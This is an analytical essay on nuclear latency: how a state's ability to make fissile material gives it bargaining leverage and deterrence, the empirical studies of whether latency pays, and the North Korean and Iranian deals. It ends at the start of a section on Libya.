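Wolfsthal's case is stronger than Gambill allows, because extra months are useful for more than changing Iran's mind. They let governments check whether a suspicious finding is a violation or a mistake, whereas a state that can break out in two weeks forces them to decide before they know. But Gambill is right that the time has value only if governments use it, and there are few precedents. Lincy and Milhollin observe that no country has ever diverted material from inspected plants and raced to build a weapon. North Korea came closest when it expelled inspectors at the end of 2002 and then separated plutonium from fuel they had been monitoring. Other governments had months to respond but did not stop it.

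## How latent capability becomes bargaining leverage

A state with latent nuclear capability can try to use it to deter an attack, to compel another government to make concessions, or to gain benefits in exchange for restraint. These uses overlap in practice but require different amounts of capability.

In March 1977, Yugoslavia had research reactors and a small reprocessing plant near Belgrade. General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, tried to deter other governments from changing the status quo by warning that the country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked. He added that whether this happened "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the first chapter of Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms*, describes the episode.

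Compellence aims to make another government change the status quo, not merely refrain from acting. In the 1960s, for example, Japanese leaders quietly linked their country's nuclear future to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had held since the Second World War.

In a sale, a state accepts limits on its nuclear capability in return for benefits, without threatening to develop it further. The United States offered Argentina and Brazil incentives to join the non-proliferation regime, although neither had used its nuclear programme to back demands. For that reason, Volpe's doctoral dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), excludes both countries from its study of coercion. It does include Libya, which gave up its enrichment equipment in 2003 for relief from sanctions. But Libya had already dismantled and boxed its centrifuges, and its officials had at first offered only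 their chemical weapons and missiles. This looks more like a sale under pressure than a threat, and counting it as coercion raises coercion's apparent success rate.

### A threat and a promise

Tristan Volpe, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School who has worked on compellence with nuclear latency for more than a decade, disputes the common view that a state gains more leverage the closer it gets to a bomb. Henry Kissinger expressed that view in 2012, when he warned that Iran's neighbours would realign towards Tehran once it reached the edge of a military capability.

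Volpe starts from the premise that the other side must believe the threat to proliferate. Great powers have good reason to fear proliferation, because even a few nuclear weapons can offset much of their conventional superiority over a weaker state. A latent state's threat to proliferate is also easier to believe than a nuclear-armed state's threat to use a weapon, which could be ruinous for the government that carried it out. Running more centrifuges is far less dangerous, and the state can do it in steps while the other side decides whether to offer it something to stop.

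The threat is weak, however, until the state has mastered enrichment or reprocessing. Volpe points out that before then, other governments have years to block its suppliers or bomb its facilities, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

A state's threat to take the next small step in its nuclear program is more credible than a threat to build a bomb. A state that builds a bomb risks sanctions and the loss of its allies, and Fuhrmann compares breakout to a card that a country can play only once. American officials could easily believe that Iran would install another cascade of centrifuges while doubting that it would build a weapon. Much of the leverage must therefore come from the fear of small advances, each of which makes a bomb a little easier to build.

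The promise to stop must be believable too. If the other side expects the state to build a bomb regardless, it has no reason to make concessions. Volpe takes this point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that a threat works only with an assurance that compliance will end it. A state can provide this assurance by accepting limits that lengthen its breakout time, by leaving its plants above ground where an enemy could bomb them, or by relying on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. Supplier countries could punish Japan through its large reactor industry, and North Korea's need for imported energy in the 1990s had a similar effect. These measures make the promise believable because they make the state easier to hurt if it breaks its word, and governments dislike them for the same reason.

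The third premise is that more capacity makes a state's threat to build a bomb more believable but its promise not to build one less believable. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) gives three reasons why the promise loses credibility. Reversing a mature programme is harder domestically, the officials and scientists who run it have gained influence over its future, and the state may have to give up more to reassure the other side than it would get in return. Volpe's dissertation adds that outsiders can monitor a programme more easily before it can make enough material for a bomb.

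A large programme might allow a more convincing promise, because a government that destroys an expensive plant gives stronger evidence of its intentions than one that closes a laboratory. Volpe replies to this reasonable objection that the governments with the most to give up are usually the least willing to do so. His premise is therefore about how hard it is to reassure others, and it does not rule out a deal with an advanced programme.

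If all three premises are right, leverage rises and then falls as capability grows. On the NPS Foundation's website, Volpe describes the curve as an upside-down U. He puts the peak, which he calls the fissile material sweet spot, just short of the ability to produce enough material for a weapon. A state enters the sweet spot when it has the parts of an enrichment or reprocessing route, typically a pilot plant with a larger one under construction. It leaves when it starts producing fissile material on a large scale.

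### How well the cases fit

Volpe (2017) tested the argument on South Korea, Japan and North Korea in the article *Atomic Leverage*. His later book covers Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, and divides each country's history into episodes to compare the same government's results at different levels of capability. The outcomes below are his judgments of whether the target met the demands.

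| Episode | Capability at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1957–60 | No home-built reactor yet | Failure |
| Japan, 1964–70 | Reactor running, work on a reprocessing plant begun | Success |
| West Germany, 1961–63 | No enrichment or reprocessing plant | Failure |
| West Germany, 1963–66 | No enrichment or reprocessing plant | Partial success |
| West Germany, 1966–69 | First enrichment facilities start in 1969 | Success |
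| North Korea, 1991–94 | Reactor and large reprocessing plant | Success |
| North Korea, 2002–08 | Separated plutonium, first nuclear test in 2006 | Failure |
| Iran, 2003–05 | Enrichment plant under construction | Partial success |
| Iran, 2009–10 | Able to make a bomb's worth of material quickly | Failure |
| Iran, 2013–15 | Breakout time of two to three months | Success |

The early failures fit the first premise. Japan and West Germany gained little while their programmes were young and did better as they approached the ability to make fissile material. The pattern is clearer in South Korea, which tried in the mid-1970s to use its contracts for a French reactor and reprocessing plant to stop American troop withdrawals, though it had neither facility yet. American officials threatened to end the security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the reprocessing contract.

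North Korea fits the second and third premises best. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for energy and political concessions. By 2007 it had far more to threaten with but was reluctant to disable its programme, and Volpe concludes that its leaders faced higher barriers to reversing it. But by then the first agreement had also collapsed, and each side had accused the other of breaking it. A country's capability usually grows with time, so it is hard to separate the effect of extra capability from the effect of a bad history by comparing early and late episodes.

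Iran is the hardest case for the theory. By Volpe's account, it could quickly produce a bomb's worth of material by 2009, which puts it past the "sweet spot" where leverage peaks, and he would predict the failure of the 2009–10 talks. Yet Iran's most successful negotiation began in 2013, when it had more centrifuges and enriched uranium. Volpe explains that a government with an advanced programme can still reassure others if it makes large concessions at the start for modest rewards. That is plausible, and the JCPOA did require Iran to give up much of its capacity before it received most of the benefits. But this explanation implies only that a deal requires the smallest concessions from a state at the sweet spot, which is a weaker claim than that its leverage peaks there.

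Being in the right zone does not guarantee success either. Volpe lists 19 attempts across all countries between 1956 and 2015, of which six succeeded, two partially succeeded and eleven failed. Pakistan's attempt in 1978–79 failed even though the country was at about the point where, under the theory, a state should be strongest. According to Volpe's dissertation, Pakistan had a pilot plant and had enriched uranium in 1978, but would not produce a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium until 1985.

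The successes also vary in size. West Germany's talks over joining the NPT count as a success, though the dissertation describes the concessions Washington made as minor. Volpe also used such episodes to locate the edges of the zone, so they aren't a fully independent test of where it lies. The cases are fairly good evidence that a state with no route to fissile material has little to bargain with, but weaker evidence that leverage declines as a state gets close to a bomb.

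### Deterrence without a bomb

In Fuhrmann's theory of latent deterrence, a state without nuclear weapons uses its ability to build them to discourage a challenge. He distinguishes three ways this could work. A state may threaten to arm itself, as Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser did in 1961 when he said that Egypt would get atomic weapons if Israel built them. It may rely on its enemies' fear that it could build and use a bomb before a war ended, which might make China or North Korea more careful with Japan. Or it may let its enemies wonder whether it already has a bomb.

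All three face the same obstacles, in varying degrees, and the most distinctive is delay. An attacker may not think far enough ahead to see that a war could end with its enemy armed, or may expect to win before that happens. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in 1939 in just over a month, and Fuhrmann doubts that any non-nuclear state today could build a bomb within days of an invasion. People also care less about consequences that arrive later. This matters most when the only threatened punishment is that the state will acquire weapons, since the leader who provoked it may have left office by then. But a nuclear attack would be terrible enough to deter most aggression even if it came a year later.

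Another obstacle is that a state that breaks out faces sanctions, damaged alliances and the cost of an arsenal, so an attacker may not believe it would do so over a minor dispute. Latent capability can also set off a race between two rivals who each fear that the other will arm first, or provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants.

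His solutions are known enrichment or reprocessing plants, high stakes and nuclear restraint. Having a plant shortens the delay, and building one is slow. Only seven of the 18 countries that tried to develop centrifuges succeeded, taking an average of ten years to reach a first demonstration plant. A working plant also makes other governments consider the possibility of a bomb. In the early 1980s Argentina and Belgium could probably have built a bomb in about the same time, but only Argentina was actively working on fissile material, and only Argentina worried foreign governments.

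High stakes make the threat believable. A country facing conquest might accept the costs of breaking out, whereas one facing a small border clash probably would not. Restraint means not moving towards a weapon in peacetime, so that an enemy believes it can keep the state unarmed by leaving it alone. Fuhrmann considers known plants and high stakes necessary for every kind of latent deterrence. Restraint is essential only when the threat is to acquire weapons, though it also makes an attack less likely in the other cases. Even when all three conditions are met, he predicts only that deterrence may succeed.

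The theory is more careful than the older claim that latent capability can replace an arsenal, but two of its conditions, high stakes and enough time to build a bomb, conflict. The stakes are highest in an invasion meant to overthrow a government, and a fast invasion leaves the least time. A limited strike on the nuclear plants leaves more time, but it may destroy the means of building a bomb, and the state may not think the damage justifies breaking out. Even the fear that a state already has a bomb may not prevent an attack. In 1991 the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device, and the coalition launched its ground war anyway.

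Fuhrmann and Volpe also give a government conflicting advice about how much capacity to hold. A shorter breakout time helps deterrence because the government could punish an attacker sooner, but it also makes a promise of restraint harder to believe if the government wants to trade its programme for concessions.

### The commitment problem

No court can enforce a promise between governments. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon's 1995 article in *International Organization*, is the standard account of the consequences. Two governments may both prefer a settlement to a war and still fail to reach one, because at least one expects the other to have a reason to break it later. Fearon paid particular attention to bargaining over sources of power, such as strategic territory, because a government that gives one up will be weaker in the next negotiation.

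Enrichment plants are a source of bargaining power. A government that offers concessions in return for nuclear restraint fears that if the other state keeps its plants, it will return with new demands. The state with the plants fears that the concessions will stop, or that the other government will do something worse, once the plants are gone. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow its government. Fuhrmann cites that war as an example of the United States' freedom to act against a country without nuclear weapons.

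An example with invented numbers shows how retained capacity affects the two sides. Suppose a year of restraint is worth 15 to the buyer, a year of running the programme is worth 6 to the seller, and they agree on a payment of 10 a year. As long as the deal lasts, the seller gets 10 a year instead of 6, and the buyer gets 5 (15 minus the payment) instead of nothing. The table shows what each would get in the second year.

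| Second year | Plants dismantled | Plants kept, ready to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | Seller 10, buyer 5 | Seller 10, buyer 5 |
| Buyer stops paying | Seller 0, buyer 15 | Seller restarts: seller 6, buyer 0 |
| Programme becomes worth 14 a year to the seller | Seller can't restart: seller 10, buyer 5 | Seller restarts: seller 14, buyer 0 |

If the seller has dismantled its plants, the buyer gets 15 by not paying, compared with 5 by paying. A seller that foresees this expects to get 10 over two years, all of it in the first. It would get 12 by running its programme, so it refuses the deal. If the seller keeps its plants, a buyer that stops paying loses the restraint and gets nothing instead of 5. The buyer therefore keeps paying, and the seller can safely sign.

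The last row shows how the plants that protect the seller from default can hurt the buyer. A new enemy or a change of government might make the programme worth 14 a year to the seller. Without plants, the seller could not act on this in the second year, but with them it will restart the programme unless the buyer raises the payment to at least 14, which would leave the buyer with 1 at most.

A compromise is to keep the plants but make them slow to restart. Suppose payments end as soon as either side breaks the deal. A buyer that defaults then gets free restraint until the plants are running again. If the delay is under four months, this is worth less than the 5 the buyer would get by paying. A seller that restarts gets nothing during the delay and 14 a year afterwards. If the delay is longer than about three and a half months, this comes to less than the agreed 10. Any delay between those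 limits keeps both sides in the deal. If the programme became worth 16 to the seller instead of 14, no delay would keep both sides in.

The specific numbers of months are arbitrary, since both limits would be ten times as long if the example covered ten years instead of one. But breakout time is the same kind of delay, and the example shows why a seller wants it to be shorter than the buyer does. It also shows why a deal that suits both governments when they sign it can fail after one of them changes its mind.

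The example leaves out the use of force. If the buyer can bomb the plants during the delay, the seller can't rely on them for security and has a reason to bury them. But Volpe counts exposed plants among the things that make a promise believable, so burying them protects the seller but makes the buyer less secure.

Volpe writes mostly about the seller's promise, but his dissertation also advises the United States to keep providing the agreed benefits for as long as a deal lasts, so that the other side has no excuse to break it. That can be hard, because a later president or Congress may not want to keep providing benefits to avert a danger that no longer seems urgent.

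### Leverage over allies

Volpe lists 19 attempts to use latent nuclear capability as leverage. Allies and partners of a great power made 13 of them and succeeded three times. Adversaries made the other six and also succeeded three times, but the numbers are too small to show that adversaries are better at it. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe 2018) traces official awareness of the practice to a 1975 CIA study. The agency had seen Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea press Washington for military help or firmer commitments, and Japan bargain over Okinawa. It expected such cases to become more common.

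A great power has reasons to keep an ally from getting nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed ally may draw it into a local war, and is harder to influence because it depends less on the great power's protection. An ally that fears its protector will abandon it can hint that it might need its own weapons if that happened. Because its nuclear plants are civilian, it can deny having made a threat. North Korea and Iran, by contrast, began to bargain after other governments had discovered their secret facilities, and they made their threats more openly.

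During the Berlin crisis of the early 1960s, West German officials tried to use American and Soviet fears of a German bomb as leverage, without much success. The main bargaining came later in the decade, over the NPT, when the government published a list of what it wanted from Moscow in exchange for signing. Its signature gave it some leverage because West Germany was building up a nuclear industry that could one day support a weapons programme. But the country also depended on American troops and NATO's nuclear arrangements, and both superpowers badly wanted it in the treaty, so it is hard to say how much of its gains came from its technology.

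Japanese Prime Minister Eisaku Sato avoided an open threat and linked Okinawa to Japan's nuclear choices only in private, to protect the alliance with the United States. The United States returned the islands in 1972, and Japan remained a non-nuclear state. Volpe makes a good case that the nuclear issue added pressure. However, the United States also wanted to keep its bases and a friendly government in Tokyo, and returning the islands served both aims.

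Dependence on protection also weakens an ally's bargaining position. When American officials threatened the security relationship in 1975, South Korea had more to lose than the United States did. An ally's latent capability seems most useful when its demand is fairly easy for its protector to meet and a complete break would hurt both.

South Korea has a large reactor industry but no commercial enrichment or reprocessing, and it now wants both. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States requires American consent to enrich uranium supplied under it. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the American government supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to that agreement and to American law. This was a change in American policy, but it did not yet give South Korea the standing consent that Japan already has.

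The South Korean government says it wants to enrich uranium for its fuel supply and does not want nuclear weapons. Its request therefore doesn't meet Volpe's definition of compellence, which requires a demand tied to the threat of a bomb. But if his theory is right, a working plant would move South Korea from its position in 1975, when its bargaining failed, towards the one from which Japan and West Germany bargained successfully. By agreeing to the request, the United States could strengthen South Korea's position in every later negotiation over troops, trade or defence costs.

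American negotiators could reduce that effect by asking for foreign ownership of the plant or continued reliance on imported equipment, either of which would make it harder for South Korea to use the plant for weapons. Volpe would add that an ally's restraint depends on the continued protection it receives in return. An enrichment plant can run for decades, so the United States would have to maintain both the conditions and the protection through many changes of government in both countries.

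## Whether latent capability has paid in practice

Political scientists have tested the arguments for latency mainly by comparing countries over several decades. They ask whether states that could make fissile material faced fewer military challenges, or got more from other governments, than states that could not. Their findings differ, partly because they count different countries as latent and different events as conflict. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), two of the main contributors to this research, wrote that very little was still known about latency.

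### Which countries count

Published totals of latent states once ranged from five, counting only countries with large fuel plants, to as many as 69, counting every country with a civil nuclear programme. An index by the political scientists Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, based on general measures of industry and expertise, gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the top score for 2001, although none of them could make fissile material.

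In 2015 Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset that counts enrichment and reprocessing facilities instead. They examined the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, since a country without one would be very unlikely to build anything more advanced, and searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources. They required two independent sources to include a facility, and at least five to conclude that a country had never tried to build one. They found 241 facilities in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. Ten of those countries went on to build nuclear weapons. The totals have since grown a little. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 facilities, and in a 2024 talk he put the number of countries at 33.

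About 40 percent of the 241 facilities were laboratories, about 30 percent were pilot plants, and about 30 percent were commercial plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach's own test treats a country as latent if it has one working laboratory, so Yugoslavia counts the same as Japan. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* later distinguished partial latency, meaning laboratory work that yields far less material than a bomb needs, from full latency, meaning a pilot or commercial plant, and predicted stronger effects for full latency. Counting only full latency fits the theory better but leaves fewer countries to compare.

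The number of plants is a poor guide to capacity. When Iran moved its enrichment work from a workshop in Tehran to Natanz in the early 2000s, the dataset gained a second Iranian plant. The test also treats a country as latent from the year its plant begins operating, even if no other government knows about it. Of the 31 countries, 21 built at least one plant in secret. An unknown plant can't deter an attack, so some of the years coded as latent can't be used to test deterrence.

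### Fewer disputes, or no difference

Fuhrmann and Tkach used their data for 1945 to 2000 to test whether latent states faced fewer militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Each observation paired a possible challenger, such as China, with a possible target, such as Japan, in a single year. With other factors held at their averages, latency in the target lowered the probability of a dispute by nearly 40 percent.

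The result held after adjusting for active weapons programmes. Latent states also seemed 77 percent more likely to start disputes, but that finding was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment, so governments seeking a bomb may have accounted for much of the difference.

The 40 percent reduction applies to an already tiny probability, because most pairs of countries have nothing to fight about. The estimate is also less certain than the number of observations suggests. Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for correlation between observations of the same pair in different years, but not between pairs with the same target. If Japan has few disputes with 50 countries for one reason, such as its alliance with the United States, that can count as 50 separate pieces of evidence. They controlled for whether the two countries in each pair were allies, but this does not capture how an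 American guarantee affects third countries' treatment of Japan. They called their findings far from definitive and did not claim to have shown that latency caused the difference.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also defined latency by enrichment and reprocessing facilities, but used a different research design and a wider set of military and bargaining outcomes. They wrote that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were about as likely as other states to be targeted in a violent dispute and no more successful at making demands, but they were more likely to face American sanctions and to start disputes.

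Some of the disagreement may come from the type of dispute. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted threats and shows of force as well as fighting, so their results could mean that latency discourages minor provocations without preventing violence. But that would fit poorly with the theory of latent deterrence, which depends on high stakes. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* cites Russian military aircraft that briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006. Nobody would expect Japan to build a bomb over that, yet it is in the standard dataset of militarized disputes. If latent states mostly avoid incidents like this, something other than latency may explain it.

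Mehta and Whitlark's results also have weaknesses. Only a few dozen countries have ever had latent capability, so a real but modest deterrent effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The finding on sanctions may also reflect U.S. suspicion more than latency itself, since the United States tends to sanction governments that it thinks want a bomb, and those governments are especially likely to build enrichment plants.

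### Later tests with the same data

*When personalism matters* (2024; in print March 2026) reuses Fuhrmann and Tkach's data for 1945 to 2000. It repeats the basic comparison and also compares each pair of countries with itself at different times, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as geography. Latent states still faced fewer disputes.

Countries with latent nuclear capability also started more disputes. In a typical pair of countries, the yearly probability that the first would start a dispute with the second was about 0.015 percent if the first was not latent and 0.021 percent if it was. That is an increase of about 40 percent, but only six more disputes in every 100,000 pair-years. The increase was concentrated in personalist dictatorships, where few institutions can restrain the leader. Even there the evidence was fairly weak, because the effect was statistically significant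 only for highly personalist governments and only by a lenient standard.

Jones and colleagues (2023), who studied whether hawkish leaders behave differently when their countries are latent, sided with Mehta and Whitlark on deterrence.

| Study | Disputes that latent states faced | Disputes that latent states started |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Nearly 40% less likely | No robust difference |
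| Mehta and Whitlark | No significant difference in violent disputes | More likely |
| Jones and colleagues | No significant difference | More likely |
| *When personalism matters* | Less likely | About 40% more likely |

These four studies are not independent tests, because they cover much the same countries and decades. *When personalism matters* also takes its measure of latency and many of its control variables from Fuhrmann and Tkach, so its agreement with them mainly shows that their result holds under a different statistical method.

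### Restrained and unrestrained programmes

Fuhrmann's 2024 book, *Influence Without Arms*, calls latent states with active weapons programmes unrestrained and the rest restrained. If latency has opposite effects in the two groups, a study that combines them could find a benefit, a harm or no effect, depending on the proportion of each.

Fuhrmann's (2024) statistical chapter in *Reaping Rewards* examines fatal disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments. For foreign policy preferences, he measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. He matched pairs in which one state had acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant with similar pairs in which neither had, then compared how their voting changed.

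Suppose one pair's similarity score rises from 50 to 56 after one of the two states builds a plant, while the score of a comparable pair with no new plant rises from 50 to 51. The method estimates the plant's effect as the difference between the two increases, five points, or 10 percent of the original score. This design is better than simply comparing latent and non-latent states because it removes lasting differences between the pairs and trends they share. It assumes that without the plant both scores would have risen by the same amount.

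When the new plant belonged to a restrained programme, Fuhrmann found that the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 percent more similar, and the effect lasted for at least six years. When it belonged to an unrestrained programme, they became 10 to 32 percent less similar. He interprets the first result as influence, but a similarity score cannot show which country moved. It would rise in the same way if the latent state had softened its own policy to reassure a rival. A government can also change its votes at the United Nations without giving up anything it cares about.

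Restrained latent states also experienced fewer international crises. American allies among them eventually received more American troops, which Fuhrmann interprets as Washington's attempt to reassure allies who were getting closer to a bomb. That is plausible, but a growing threat from a neighbour could also lead an ally to build a plant and the United States to send troops at about the same time.

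Fuhrmann finds that restrained latent states can dissuade their rivals from building nuclear weapons, while unrestrained programmes encourage arms races. Restraint has little effect on a rival that wants the bomb for another reason. North Korea probably expected its first nuclear test to make South Korea more determined to get a bomb, but it went ahead because it was more worried about the United States.

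Unrestrained programmes deterred conflict much less reliably and ran a significant risk of preventive attack. Fuhrmann and Tkach's finding that a country's pursuit of weapons had no connection with the number of disputes it faced may be consistent with that risk, since a count dominated by border incidents and naval confrontations could easily miss the danger of an air raid on a nuclear plant. Because such raids are rare, much of the argument has to rest on case histories. Fuhrmann calls the book's statistics secondary to its qualitative evidence.

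*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that a working enrichment or reprocessing plant makes a preventive strike less attractive. By the time a country has one, its nuclear facilities are usually numerous and spread out, some may be underground, and bombing them could release radioactive material. Brazil's, for example, are in four of its states. The chapter notes that past attacks tended to come before the targets were operating, but the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 show that working plants and a site deep under a mountain may not be enough to prevent an attack.

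### What the comparisons cannot show

The effect of latency is hard to isolate because the reasons governments build enrichment plants can also affect their security. Some build them because they feel threatened, which would make latency look dangerous even if it had no effect. Others, such as the Netherlands, build them because they are rich, technically advanced and at peace with their neighbours, which would make latency look protective. Researchers can reduce this bias by controlling for wealth, alliances and rivalry, but they cannot control for factors they cannot measure.

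The data show clear signs of this selection. *When personalism matters* estimates that the yearly probability of being latent is 9.9 percent for a typical personalist dictatorship and 5.3 percent for a typical government of another kind. Suppliers influence the selection too. Fuhrmann and Tkach report that 27 of the 31 countries in their data built at least one plant with state-approved foreign help. Suppliers presumably prefer to help countries they trust or need, and those countries might have had better relations with other governments even without a plant.

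Comparing each country with its own past, as the newer studies do, solves only part of the problem, because a government may change its foreign policy around the time it builds a plant. Argentina announced in November 1983 that it had enriched uranium, and a civilian president replaced its military rulers the next month. Its relations with Brazil improved over the following years. A researcher using this comparison could attribute to the plant an improvement that was due more to the change of government.

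The studies also leave out some of the possible dangers of seeking latency. When Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Israeli officials were confident that the site was Syria's only weapons-related capability. Syria therefore had no enrichment or reprocessing plant that would have made it latent under these definitions, so the bombing does not count as an attack on a latent state. Because the comparisons begin when a state's first plant opens, they omit the danger of the years before, which a government deciding whether to start a programme would want to know about.

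Dividing 31 countries into restrained and unrestrained programmes, or into laboratories and larger plants, leaves some very small groups. The number of country pairs can make these groups look larger than they are. Another 50 years of data about Japan would add detail about Japan but not another latent state. A few cases, such as Iraq, could considerably change an estimate for unrestrained programmes.

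Private bargaining is harder still to study, because a successful hint may never become public. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) uses event data, which record interactions between governments, to study how latency affects American offers of cooperation. Event data cover a wider range of behaviour than counts of disputes, but they are unlikely to include a promise made in a closed meeting until someone reports it. There is also usually no document showing that a government considered a challenge and decided against it because it feared the other state might build a bomb.

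The available records show what latent states believed more clearly than how others reacted. In 1987 the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that officials in Madrid saw their ability to make nuclear weapons as a powerful deterrent against countries in North Africa. In the early 2000s, North Korean officials showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium and told them they had now seen North Korea's deterrent. Both episodes are good evidence that governments tried to use latency or thought they could, but neither shows that anyone in North Africa or Washington behaved differently as a result.

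### Whether visible restraint explains the difference

If restraint reassures rivals, as Fuhrmann argues, latency can bring influence to one country and an air raid to another, which would reconcile the two findings. But this requires other governments to recognise restraint. Fuhrmann acknowledges that his statistics record what the latent state was doing, while deterrence depends on what others thought it was doing. The two can be very different. In July 1972 American diplomats reported in a telegram that India had no plans to develop nuclear weapons, although India was already working towards a test and exploded a nuclear device two years later. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, and the United States invaded the following year. India would rank as more threatening than Iraq in a dataset based on conduct, but less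 threatening in one based on American beliefs.

Even officials within one government may read the same programme differently. Fuhrmann notes that some Israeli officials disagreed with Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu about Iran's intentions. So a government may attack a state that it does not believe is restrained, even if a historian would judge that it is.

*How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty* (Fuhrmann, 2015), an early conference paper, gives some reason to doubt that visible signals provide much protection. It found no detectable relationship between how often other states challenged a latent country and any of three signals: public statements of interest in a bomb, international commitments such as joining the NPT, and large investments in nuclear power. Countries led by former rebels faced significantly more disputes, which the paper attributes to their reputation for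 aggression.

This does not refute the argument in the later book. Joining the NPT is a fairly weak sign of restraint, since almost every country has joined, including some that later broke the treaty's rules. Avoiding work on explosives and test sites may be more reassuring, if outsiders can verify it. Still, the paper found no protective effect from some of the most obvious ways a government can show that its programme is peaceful.

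Whether a country was attacked may also affect how researchers classify its programme. Historians know a great deal about Iraq's weapons effort because inspectors examined it after the country's defeat in 1991. A similar effort in a country that nobody attacked might have left much less evidence, so researchers would be more likely to classify it as restrained. This would make restrained programmes look safer than unrestrained ones even if latency had no effect on conflict.

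Cause and effect can also be hard to separate. Fuhrmann dates Iraq's all-out pursuit of a bomb from at least 1981, the year Israel destroyed its Osirak reactor. A researcher who codes one value per year has to decide whether that pursuit had already begun when Israel attacked. If the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit fully, coding the whole year as unrestrained would make the attack look like a result of a decision it had helped cause. Good relations can also cause restraint, because a government whose rivals are becoming friendlier has less reason to build a bomb.

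Advice based on the book usually refers to perceptions rather than conduct. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, argued that American allies able to make fissile material should find it easier to gain leverage because few foreign observers think they are running crash weapons programmes. That is a sensible reading of the theory, but the statistical analysis did not test quite the same claim.

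A more direct test would classify each programme by what rival governments believed about it before a dispute began, and see whether those beliefs predicted the governments' behaviour better than the programme's actual aims did. Declassified intelligence makes this possible for part of the Cold War. In 1958, for example, the CIA was already considering whether Belgium might want a bomb if France and West Germany built one. Most of the equivalent papers on recent programmes are still secret, so Fuhrmann relies on case studies to learn how rivals judged them.

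## Deals that traded activity for retained capacity

The terms of actual agreements can show what a particular government received for a particular promise, which statistical comparisons can't. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in 1994, Libya gave up its whole weapons effort in December 2003, and Iran accepted a temporary halt in 2013 and long-term limits in 2015. The three countries kept very different amounts of capacity, so they could go back on their promises at very different speeds. The restart times in the table are rough judgments.

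| Agreement | What stopped | What the state kept | Promised payment | Time to restart | How fast the payer could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production, work on two larger reactors | All its plants and its used fuel | Two power reactors, fuel oil, better relations | Weeks to months | Oil at once, reactors at any stage |
| Libya, 2003 | The entire programme | A research reactor | An end to most American sanctions | Many years | By presidential order |
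| Iran, 2013 | Enrichment above 5 percent, new centrifuges | Every centrifuge | $6 billion to $7 billion in temporary relief | Weeks | Within six months |
| Iran, 2015 | Enrichment above 3.67 percent, about half the enriching centrifuges, the original Arak reactor | 5,060 enriching centrifuges, with over 14,000 idle or in storage | Lifting of nuclear-related sanctions | Months | Three to six months in practice |

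### North Korea's freeze

Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994), North Korea had a month to shut down a small working reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and to stop building two much larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange the construction of two modern power reactors by 2003 and to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was finished. It also promised steps towards normal relations and a formal assurance that it would not use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

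The terms of the deal only paused North Korea's existing programme, although American officials claimed in their talking points that it "terminates" the programme. North Korea did not have to finish dismantling its plants until the new reactors were complete. The used fuel from its working reactor held enough plutonium for several weapons and would stay in the country until key parts of the first new reactor began to arrive. The deal also delayed a special inspection of suspected nuclear waste sites by at least five years (Congressional Research Service, 2001). The inspection mattered because the CIA thought North Korea had failed to account for one or two bombs' worth of plutonium.

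This order of steps dealt with the commitment problem by giving each government something to withhold until the other had done its part. It kept the plutonium plants shut for eight years. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* cites the American diplomat Thomas Hubbard, who concluded in 2003 that without the deal North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then. That figure presumably assumes the two larger reactors would have been running for years, so it is best read as an upper limit.

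Both governments were slow to deliver the rest. The United States had promised to reduce trade barriers within three months but did not ease its sanctions until June 2000. Builders poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002, only a year before the whole project was due to be finished. North Korea, meanwhile, had started work on uranium enrichment. The freeze did not cover enrichment, because the list of frozen facilities published by KEDO, the consortium building the new reactors, contains only plutonium plants and reactors. But Washington regarded enrichment as a violation of North Korea's wider promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who opposed the deal, later called the intelligence about the enrichment work "the hammer I had been looking for".

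KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November 2002. North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart the frozen plants, the inspectors left on 31 December, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. The United States saved the cost of the oil but, within about two months, lost the freeze, the inspectors and any control over the stored fuel.

### Libya's surrender

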